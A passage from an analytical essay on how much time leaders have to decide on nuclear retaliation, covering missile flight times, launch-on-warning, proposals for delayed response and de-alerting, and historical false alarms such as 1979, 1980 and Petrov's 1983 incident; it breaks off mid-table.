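where d is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. They then add a minute for the engines to burn and another for re-entry. Because of the square root, a quarter of the distance still takes half the time. The route from Pakistan's Sargodha air base to New Delhi is only about 7 per cent as long as a typical flight between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the flight takes more than a quarter as long.

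| Route | Distance (km) | Flight time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sargodha to New Delhi | 581 | 8 |
| Agra to Lahore | 608 | 8 |
| Agra to Karachi | 1,128 | 10 |
| Sargodha to Mumbai | 1,470 | 11 |
| Near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 | 13 |

On a depressed trajectory, a missile could cover 600 km in about 300 seconds. Scientific American, reporting on the work behind that estimate, says a radar India had imported from Israel could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave a little over three minutes before impact. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and that India's newer Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six, and considers it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile landed.

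Mian and colleagues reach almost the same conclusion. They calculate that radars and satellites would give about the same amount of warning, at best enough to confirm that the signal was genuine, and that leaders would have no time to consult or deliberate. Any response before impact would have to be decided in advance and automatic, which they warn would create a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war. They offer this as a reason to doubt the value of early-warning systems in the region. Someone who thought retaliation had to come before impact could use the same calculations to argue for automation.

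*Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives flight times of two to five minutes for India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile to reach Pakistani territory, and ten to fifteen minutes for Pakistan's subsonic cruise missiles to reach India. These times fit targets fairly near the border, but a cruise missile travelling at Mach 0.8 would need over half an hour to get from Sargodha to New Delhi, several times longer than a ballistic missile.

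An opinion article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, points out that Europe also had short reaction times during the Cold War, when both sides had nuclear missiles close to the front. New technology is not the main reason for South Asia's short reaction times. A missile from Sargodha could already reach New Delhi in about eight minutes in 2003, and no weapon since has changed that by more than a few minutes.

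### The Korean peninsula

Seoul and Pyongyang are closer still, about 200 km apart. The method Mian and colleagues used gives a coasting time of 202 seconds, and adding their two minutes brings the total to a little over five minutes. This is probably too high. Wright and Tracy note that missiles with ranges below 400 km never leave the atmosphere on the most efficient arc, so the phases overlap.

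The two capitals are equally close to each other's missiles, but they face different decisions. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so if the North attacked Seoul, the American president would decide whether to retaliate with them. The president would be thousands of kilometres away and have undamaged forces. The five minutes would matter a great deal for shelters and missile defences, but they would not set a deadline for the president's decision.

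North Korea's leader could be the target of a first strike on Pyongyang, and the country is not known to have any early-warning satellites. With the American delays, he would have 5 − 11 − 2 = −8 minutes to decide. Even a leader already on the line would probably be dead before anyone had finished assessing the warning. This may help explain why North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system.

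### Russia and China

Russia and the United States have both had warning satellites since the 1970s, and Mian and colleagues describe both as having a launch-on-warning posture. But the two countries face different threats. American Trident missiles are accurate enough on the usual arc to attack silos. *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond*, a briefing from the late 1990s, rates their capability against Russian silos as very high if half their warheads land within 50 metres of the target, and still significant at 100 metres. It also notes that a submarine attack would come with extremely short warning and be difficult to assess in time.

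A missile fired from a submarine 1,850 km from a silo takes 12.5 minutes to reach it. Assuming American delays, the formula gives a decision time of 12.5 − 11 − 7.5, or minus six minutes. If the Russian president is already on the line and needs no briefing, the decision time is zero. Russian procedures may be faster, and silos deep in Siberia are further from the sea, so the true figure could be several minutes longer. Even so, ordinary ballistic missiles clearly gave Russian leaders reason to worry about their warning time long before anyone deployed a hypersonic glider.

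For decades China relied on riding out an attack and retaliating later, so its leaders did not have to decide within minutes. In 2021 Tracy and Wright noted reports that China was developing a satellite warning system with Russian help. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have since described a move towards "early warning counterstrike", which amounts to launch on warning. American missiles have not become much faster in that time, but if China adopts this posture, its leaders will have only minutes to decide because they have chosen to act before impact and now have sensors that would let them try.

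### Where the claim holds

The table applies the same American delays to each case. The delay before the decision is 11 minutes, or five if the leader is on the line and needs no briefing. The delay after the decision is 7.5 minutes to save silo missiles, or two minutes to get an order out of a capital. Delays in other countries may be quite different, so the comparison between rows is more useful than any single number.

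| Attack | Flight time | Decision time, usual delays | Decision time, leader on the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia to US silos, usual arc | 30 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| Glider to US silos, ignoring drag | 24 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Submarine to Washington, depressed trajectory | 7 | −6 | 0 |
| Submarine to Russian silos, usual arc | 12.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Pakistan to New Delhi, usual arc | 8 | −5 | 1 |
| Pakistan to New Delhi, depressed trajectory | 5 | −8 | −2 |
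| Seoul area to Pyongyang | 5 | −8 | −2 |

The first premise of the argument for delegation, that newer weapons and shorter distances leave less time, is wrong as a general statement. Gliders do not greatly reduce the time the United States would have after a Russian launch. They might leave the president a few minutes less, and the row in the table overstates even that loss. But they make the target harder to predict and could delay radar confirmation until it is too late to use, so it is reasonable to make the narrower claim that gliders leave less time for a well-informed decision. Cruise missiles launched from nearby can sharply reduce warning time, but mainly for coastal and regional targets.

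The very short times in the table result from short distances, and most have been that short for decades. They are a serious problem for India, Pakistan and North Korea, and for any capital within reach of a submarine, even if nobody builds another hypersonic weapon. A more accurate premise would be that warning time is already too short for some leaders to decide before impact, and that China may soon choose to put its own leaders in that position.

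## Whether a decision must be made before the warheads land

The second premise of the argument for delegation is that the decision must be made before impact. Without this premise, a short warning time does not force a quick decision, because a president who is willing to retaliate afterwards may have hours or days to decide. Whether this premise holds depends on what a country would lose by waiting.

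### Three moments to retaliate

A leader can launch on warning, before any warhead has landed, or ride out the attack until they all have. A third option is to wait for at least one nuclear explosion to confirm the attack, then launch while other warheads are still in flight.

People use the official American name, "launch under attack", in two senses. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a private group that publishes declassified documents, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it during the Cold War exactly as they defined launch on warning. Lewis also uses it for a launch before impact. But Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, used it for a later launch, according to Blair. He says its commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction.

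The State Department says that a decision to launch under attack would rest on warnings from several independent sensors. Wright, Hartung and Gronlund (2020), in *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles*, find the term "launch under attack" misleading, because nobody can be certain of an attack until something explodes. The Canadian Pugwash Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, warns that some strategists use another term, "launch on warning", to mean firing before the enemy has launched anything.

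| | Launch on warning | Launch after the first detonations | Riding out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of the attack | Satellites, perhaps radars | Confirmed explosions as well | Damage reports as well |
| Silo missiles available | Nearly all, if the order comes in time | Those the attack has not yet reached | Those that survive |
| Bombers available | Those that take off in time | The same | The same |
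| Submarines at sea | All | All | All |

Only the silo missiles depend much on when the president decides. Bombers can take off on a warning and come back if it is false.

The value of waiting for the first explosion depends on whether the warheads arrive together. Suppose a submarine missile hit Washington at minute 10 and the warheads for the silos were due at minute 30. With the delays used earlier, an order given as late as minute 22.5 would still save the silo missiles, so the explosion would rule out a false alarm and leave more than 12 minutes to give the order. But the explosion might also have killed the president. If the attacker timed every warhead to land at once, waiting for the first explosion would amount to riding out the attack.

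### The case for keeping a prompt option

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time. The House had wanted it to examine a smaller role for launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate broadened the subject. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is the resulting paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. The team interviewed 33 experts, mostly current and former officials, held a workshop and ran two table-top exercises. The team concedes that many of its conclusions are subjective.

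Chambers and colleagues describe three situations in which a president might gain from using nuclear weapons quickly. An enemy might have used a few in a regional war, and the president might want to deter it from using more. The president might want to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy could fire them. Or an attack might be about to destroy American forces or the links to them. In the first case, the pressure would build over hours or days. In the second, the president might have only minutes or hours, but the enemy would not yet have fired. Only the third would require a decision before enemy warheads landed, and Chambers and colleagues consider it the most dangerous but least likely.

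Supporters of keeping the ability to launch before impact argue that it discourages an attack in two ways. An attacker cannot be sure of destroying the silo missiles on the ground, so it cannot count on leaving the United States with a small force and no choice but to give in. It must also fear that a president with minutes to think will answer with hundreds of warheads. Harold Brown similarly thought in 1970 that the prospect of launch on warning would make attacking the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". As defence secretary, he later supported putting launch under attack into the war plan.

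The National Security Archive reports that President Reagan, in a secret directive, told nuclear planners not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but to keep Moscow unsure what the United States would do. According to Chambers and colleagues, successive administrations have kept the policy of not relying on it.

In 2023, a bipartisan commission that Congress set up to review US strategic posture stressed the traditional purposes of nuclear weapons, such as deterring enemies and reassuring allies, and said that American weapons should keep targeting what adversaries "value most", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). To serve these aims, retaliation must be credible, but it doesn't have to come within half an hour. These aims support a prompt launch only if a slower one might not happen.

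The benefit also comes from the attacker's uncertainty, so it doesn't require a president to launch early in a real attack. By then deterrence has failed, and an early launch must be justified by its military effects. In 1979 William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, doubted that it could be. He wrote that the launch plan targeted Soviet silos that would already be empty, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. He also thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American silos were under attack. His superiors did not take his advice to cancel the option.

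### Use or lose

Starr, Collins and colleagues (2015) write in *New terminology to help prevent accidental nuclear war* that the fear of a disarming strike creates immense pressure to use weapons or lose them. In the United States, this problem began with the limits of 1960s technology. Wright and colleagues explain that early submarine missiles could not destroy hardened targets and that the Pentagon did not trust its radio links to the submarines. It therefore considered the silo missiles essential, and when Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten them, the Air Force put them on constant alert.

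Neither limit still applies in the same way. The Trident II is now more accurate than the Minuteman, and its larger warhead is more powerful than either Minuteman type. Wright and colleagues count about 900 warheads on submarine missiles and 400 on silo missiles in 2020. Of the 14 submarines, two were always in overhaul and eight to ten were usually at sea. If the 12 working submarines shared the warheads evenly, those at sea carried 600 to 750. An attack that destroyed every silo, airfield and port would leave all the warheads at sea, and the president could fire them the next day.

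Chambers and colleagues largely accept this. They judge that Russia almost certainly could not destroy most American forces unless it became dramatically better at finding submarines. They see little pressure to launch in an attack that threatened only some of the silos. The pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they call extremely unlikely.

If the president waited, the United States might lose fewer silo missiles than the phrase "use or lose" implies. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. It also cites an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after the attack than before it, because many Russian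 silos would be empty. The paper reports these findings second-hand, and they must depend on assumptions about Russian accuracy. If they are even roughly right, the president would lose much less by waiting.

Accepting losses instead of hurrying is also an old idea. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, saying that the United States would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. A critique from the Carter administration granted that a president could decide within minutes but said that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

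### When the order itself is in danger

Surviving submarines are of little use if a decapitation attack leaves nobody able to order them to fire. Chambers and colleagues regard a cruise missile or hypersonic glider aimed at the leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. A president who thought the command system was fragile might order a strike early even if every submarine was safe.

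How fragile the system is depends on what happened before the attack. Wright and colleagues point out that the Pentagon designed it to survive a large Russian strike and still communicate with the submarines. Chambers and colleagues reply, in effect, that a large strike might come at the end of a long war in which the enemy had already been attacking satellites and computer networks. In 2019 they thought the system met the needs of the time but would need significant investment to cope with that kind of war.

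A decapitation strike sets a deadline for authorising retaliation, but the weapons can be launched much later. Giving officers advance authority and using automatic retaliation systems are two ways to ensure that an order still goes out if the leaders are killed. Other proposals give people more time or make a hasty decision less final.

### A delayed response

Winnefeld proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". On receiving a warning, the president could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off at once and any silo missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if no warheads landed, but the forces would carry it out if the attack killed the president.

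| President's choice | The attack is real | The warning is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch at once | Retaliation | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Do nothing | Possibly no retaliation | A close call |
| Order a delayed response | Retaliation, even if the president dies | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld gives no financial cost. The military would lose the silo missiles that the attack destroys during the delay. He would still keep silo missiles, partly so that a president who is certain could launch immediately. Critics say that bombers already provide a response that the president can recall. He answers that bombers are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive or stay in contact.

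The main objection is that a delayed order takes effect unless someone stops it. Winnefeld concedes that such an order could start a war if it was based on a false warning and then either the president died with no successor at hand or the whole command system failed. From watching many exercises, he judges this combination far less likely than a president making a bad choice under pressure. But he treats the three events as unrelated. Falcone and colleagues describe an attacker who fakes a warning on several systems and then disrupts communications. They think the hours of delay and the alternative communication links would probably prevent disaster, since no real explosions would have damaged anything.

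Falcone and colleagues also want the delayed response to replace launch under attack, not supplement it. They argue that as long as an immediate launch is available, a president will feel pressure to use it or to justify not using it. Replacing it would relieve that pressure more than Winnefeld's version would, but it would also remove the uncertainty that Chambers and colleagues value.

A delayed order lets a president who reaches the phone in time protect against decapitation without irreversibly starting a war. It doesn't add any minutes before impact, however. In the earlier example of a ten-minute missile flight to Washington with the usual delays, the president couldn't give even a delayed order in time.

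### Taking missiles off alert

Taking a missile off alert, or de-alerting it, means making a physical change that keeps crews from launching it for some time. Wright and colleagues propose using the safety switch already in each American silo, which maintenance crews turn to prevent a launch while they work inside. This would require only a presidential order and would cost very little. They also propose deleting launch on warning from the war plans and replacing the hurried conference with a slower procedure.

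The usual objection to de-alerting is that a crisis would start a race to put missiles back on alert. If the United States began doing so, Russia might think an attack was coming, or might strike before the work was finished. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review rejected de-alerting for this reason. So did a bipartisan commission in 2009 under William Perry and James Schlesinger, both former defence secretaries, which recommended giving presidents more time and information instead. Chambers and colleagues agree with both, and add that if a president secretly ruled out prompt launch while hinting in public that it was still possible, adversaries might well find out.

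Wright and colleagues answer that the race to re-alert cannot start if the United States has given up re-alerting in a crisis. But they also argue that Russia would still have to attack the silos, because the United States might re-alert the missiles after an attack. Both claims can be true only if the missiles stay off alert throughout a crisis and return to use after an attack. Russian planners and a future president under pressure to break the rule would both have to believe that.

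Taking American missiles off alert might also help persuade Beijing not to adopt launch on warning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), which argued that American nuclear policy influences Chinese policy more than any other outside factor. It noted that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new. China has since moved towards an early-warning posture while the American missiles stayed on alert, so the argument remains untested.

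### Retiring the silo missiles

If the United States had no silo missiles, an attack could not force the president to choose between using and losing them. In 2016, Perry, who had co-chaired the 2009 commission, called for scrapping them. Two former heads of the American strategic forces, James Cartwright and Lee Butler, have also argued for doing so. This would save the money needed to develop and build a replacement missile, which was officially estimated at $100 billion when Wright and colleagues wrote. The United States would not have to reduce its total number of warheads, because submarine missiles can carry more than they now do.

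Supporters of silo missiles argue that the silos would absorb hundreds of Russian warheads that could otherwise hit something else, and that an attack on so many targets in the middle of the country would be too large for any president to leave unanswered. Without the silos, Chambers and colleagues write, an attacker could cripple American forces by hitting a small set of targets. Supporters also see the missiles as a reserve in case submarines become easier to find or a warhead type turns out to be faulty. The worry about faulty warheads has some basis, because submarine missiles carry two types in roughly equal numbers and virtually all of the larger type are already in service. If the other type failed, there would be almost no spare larger warheads to replace it.

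Wright and colleagues reply that missiles off alert would serve all these purposes just as well. That seems right for most of them, since a missile can absorb an enemy warhead only by staying in its silo, and a reserve for some future failure need not be ready within minutes. These are reasons to own silo missiles, but they have little bearing on whether to launch them before impact.

Politics has also protected the silos. In 2014 two senators from states with missile bases added a clause to a spending bill that barred the Pentagon from paying for the environmental assessment it legally needed before eliminating any silos.

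Chambers and colleagues raise a different solution to the silos' vulnerability, which is to put some missiles on vehicles. They call this the most straightforward way to make the force more survivable, but also costly, disruptive and politically unpopular. The Obama administration considered and rejected mobile missiles.

### Stronger command links and a clear successor

In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) calls for a command system robust enough to direct retaliation long after an attack. If alternate command posts, aircraft and radio links kept working after a decapitation strike, a president would have no reason to decide early for fear of losing contact with the forces. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that maintaining and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. That figure covers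 the whole system, not only the parts that would have to survive an attack.

No amount of money can guarantee that the communications links would survive. Chambers and colleagues note that the system must also help commanders combine nuclear and conventional operations in a regional war, so the Pentagon may have to choose between that and making the links more durable. Even with perfect radios, a successor could give an order only if officers knew who the successor was, could reach that person and could verify their identity. Planning for succession costs much less than new satellites, but it takes senior officials' time, and Chambers and colleagues expect it to be hard to get them to take part in exercises.

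Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes of warning in a large missile attack, and they suggest working first on preventing false alarms. They make an exception for attacks on the capital, where a few extra minutes might let the president escape.

### Earlier warning, hotlines and shared data

A government could gain far more time by noticing preparations for an attack. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to spot departures from it. Chambers and colleagues say this ability has withered and recommend rebuilding it. Doing so would take intelligence staff away from other work, and analysts might read too much into an exercise. Chambers and colleagues consider this risk manageable because such an early warning would prompt planning, not a launch.

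Leaders can also contact each other to check a warning. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and a message on it could identify a test launch or an accident. Such links are cheap. In 2000 the two governments also agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging missile-warning data, but they never opened it. Data from a second country's sensors could show that a warning was false, which would be most useful to a country with poor satellites.

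Hotlines and shared data are both hard to trust. A government that had launched an attack would deny it and might falsify its data, so a reassuring message would be least convincing in a severe crisis. A call also takes up some of the few minutes available. Hotlines and shared data are therefore most useful before an alarm, or to a leader who is prepared to wait for impact and wants to know what to do in the meantime.

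### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe measures are safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. The measures in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) include changes to the forces, limits on the president's sole authority and devices that would let commanders destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. Such a device would make an early launch less final, but an enemy who learned its code could use it too.

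In a fail-safe review, independent experts with access to secret information look for weaknesses across the whole system and recommend repairs. It costs little and needs no treaty. A commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, carried out the first American review and set out more than 50 steps in 1992. Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had lobbied for the new review, says the aim was to find better safeguards, including against false warnings.

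According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. The findings do not appear to be public, and the "Final Report" on the same page is the Kirkpatrick commission's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new review recommended more time for the president or whether the government has changed anything. The main weakness of such reviews is that they can only advise, and secrecy makes it hard to see whether the government follows their advice.

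### Where the deadline is real

Other countries differ in how much they would lose by waiting. Soviet planners saw riding out an attack as a way to give leaders time, and they hardened some silos against nearby explosions. Sources disagree about what Russia would do now. Blair considered launch on warning central to Russia's posture, and the National Security Archive thinks Vladimir Putin's statements in 2018 support his view. Wright and colleagues cite work suggesting that the Soviet Union was never able to launch on warning and that Russia may not be able to today. The premise that leaders must decide before the warheads land is most convincing for a state such as North Korea, whose leader could not be confident that any command post would survive.

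For the United States, the second premise, that a decision must be made before the warheads land, holds for the silo missiles, and for the president's authority if the command system might not outlast the president. It does not hold for retaliation as a whole. A president has about 11 minutes to decide because the United States has chosen to keep the option of launching its silo missiles before impact. Giving steps to machines to meet that deadline would speed up the process for the sake of an option that US policy is not to rely on.

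## False alarms and the time needed to recognise them

The third premise of the argument for delegation is that people cannot decide well in the time left. No president has ever had to respond to a real nuclear attack, so the closest evidence comes from false alarms. These alarms also support an argument against hurrying. A false alarm does little harm once someone recognises it, but that takes time, and a leader with less time is more likely to have to decide while the alarm still looks real.

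Four false alarms come up repeatedly, two American and two Russian. Memos give times to the minute for the American ones, but the timings for the Russian ones are rougher because outsiders depend largely on what participants said later.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the computers automatically passed it on to other command centres. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the next few minutes to President Carter in a report enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The duty officer in the Pentagon's war room called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. Within 60 seconds, officers there and at Strategic Air Command had noticed discrepancies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way,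 but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers knew this because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and nobody called the higher conference.

Ten fighters still took off in response to the alarm, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The president's emergency command plane also took off, but the president was not on board.

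Sources disagree on several details. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, not six, as the time NORAD took to become confident that there was no attack. Perhaps the conference reached its view first and NORAD's formal assessment followed. According to a headline on another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but this contradicts both accounts and is probably a mistake.

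NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

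Harold Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Virginia Schaefer's 1981 article in *Science for the People* describes a low-level alert in which missile crews took their launch keys out of strong boxes. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and probably had the best records.

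It is also unclear how far up the alarm went. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. Gates blames an exercise tape, which would place the call in November 1979. But Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., so the call fits that night better. Gates may have combined details of the two alarms.

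### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May and early June 1980, a circuit in the device that prepared these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos.

*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, gives the elapsed times for 3 June. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, adds some detail. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a second memo from Brown, gives the time officers took to recognise the error.

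| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2 to 3 | Officers at the command posts recognise the warning as false |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
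| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The error was recognisable because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had all supposedly landed already. NORAD's own officers saw no missiles on their display because their data took another route, and they could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

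Bartholomew (1980), in the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, says the alarm lasted about three minutes, which matches the time officers took to recognise the error, but that the conference ended only after 32 minutes, when they closed the incident. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off as a precaution, after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming, and the plane stayed up for hours.

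Carter was not on the conference. He read a fact sheet about the alarm two days later, according to Brzezinski (1980).

The same fault had already shown 9,000 missiles at one command post for a few seconds on 28 May. After 3 June, programmers installed a check to catch the error, but it failed on 6 June, when displays at Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 missiles and the bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD had been running the system in the same configuration to find the fault. Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents, but Harold Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get it to fail again.

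### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported the launch of one missile from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow. The cause turned out to be sunlight, reflected off high clouds at an angle that made a satellite's sensors register it as the heat of rocket engines.

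Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new satellite system. The ground radars had detected nothing, but they could not have detected real missiles for several more minutes. By his own account, he took about five minutes to decide and thought the odds that the alarm was real were roughly even. Officers could be sure it was false only considerably later, when no missiles appeared on the radars.

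Petrov had no power to order a launch, though writers often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Other officers would have had to accept the warning before it reached anyone who could order one. Accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went, and no public evidence shows that it reached Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader.

The false alarm came at a dangerous moment, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The Archive concludes from this and other documents that in 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike.

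### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could be the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind its radars. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

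The sensors correctly detected a big rocket climbing. Within several minutes, operators could tell from its path that it was heading away from Russia and that the warning was false. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, the Russian counterpart of the football, for the first time. If so, this is the only one of the four alarms known to have reached a head of state before it was resolved. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that the alert was as serious as Yeltsin made it sound.

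### How often alarms happen

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that American officers held to evaluate warnings. At the lowest level, duty officers hold a missile display conference. They held 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. In those 18 months they held another 147, about two a week, to judge whether something might threaten North America.

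Only four of these led to a threat assessment conference, including the alarms of 9 November and 3 June. No warning had ever led to a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president. Schaefer writes that before 1979 threat assessment conferences took place only every few years, so these 18 months were unusually bad.

The other two alarms are less famous, but they show what an alarm looks like when the sensors themselves have detected something. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes a call at four in the morning on 3 October. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile due to land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Harold Brown, but decided against it because no second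 radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attribute the report to a rocket body falling out of orbit. In *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), written two days after the alarm, Odom had thought that explanation was becoming less likely.

In March 1980, Soviet forces fired several missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the predicted landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A second kind of sensor would not have exposed the alarm as false, because the missiles were real and it would have detected them too.

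Repairs did not end the problem. About four years later, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from Congress's auditors at the GAO, noted that the American system was still reporting false events. More recent counts do not appear to be public.

### How a crisis changes what an alarm means

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. If a real attack always sets off an alarm, it can be written as:

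**P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)**

p is the chance of an attack on a given day, judged before any alarm, f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, and P is the chance that an alarm is real. Four threat assessment conferences in 547 days give an f of 0.73 per cent. Nobody knows p, so the values below are illustrative. The first corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack in a year.

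| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 in 27,000 |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 12% |
| Extreme crisis | 1 in 100 | 58% |

The warning system is equally good in all three rows. In calm times almost every alarm is false because attacks are so much rarer than faults, falling rockets and odd reflections. In the extreme crisis, an identical alarm is more likely to be real than false. A leader would therefore be right to believe it more readily, but if it was false, that readiness would make a mistaken launch more likely.

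The calculation also shows why a few more minutes can matter so much. Suppose a second sensor would detect a real attack 99 times out of 100, and it detects nothing. The chance that the attack is real falls from 58 per cent to 1.4 per cent in the extreme crisis, and from 12 per cent to about 0.1 per cent in the ordinary one. But the lack of a detection is evidence only once the sensor should have detected an attack. Petrov's radars had detected nothing when he made his decision, which was weak evidence because it was too early to expect them to detect incoming missiles.

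Something like this seems to have happened in 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tension between the superpowers was low, so officers were sceptical from the start. In a crisis, f would probably rise too, since both sides would be moving forces and testing equipment. Each alarm would then be less believable, but there would be more of them.

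### How many alarms would outlast the time available

A simple model shows how the danger depends on time. Assume that the time needed to expose a false alarm varies at random around an average of m minutes, and that an alarm which has already lasted a while is no harder or easier to clear in the next minute than a new one. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The share of alarms still unresolved after t minutes is then:

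**u = e^(−t ÷ m)**

If false alarms take an average of two minutes to recognise, about 22 per cent would still look real after three minutes, 8 per cent after five and 0.7 per cent after ten. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published enough resolution times to test the model. Gates writes that Brzezinski believed the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The share of false alarms still unrecognised would fall from 22 per cent at three minutes to 3 per cent at seven.

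An average recognition time of two minutes roughly fits June 1980, when officers recognised the error in two or three minutes. It is too short for the other alarms, which took about five minutes or more. But those alarms may not be typical, because they got far enough for someone to record them, while officers dismissed most of the 147 possible threats at the lowest level. The table therefore includes two averages.

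The time that matters here is longer than the president's decision time. Officers can keep checking a warning while others fetch and brief the president, right up to the last moment for giving an order. That interval is the flight time, minus the two minutes before the first warning and the minutes needed after the order. With the delays used earlier, this gives:

| The alarm seems to show | Minutes to expose it | Unresolved, average 2 minutes | Unresolved, average 6 minutes |
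| --- | --- | --- | --- |
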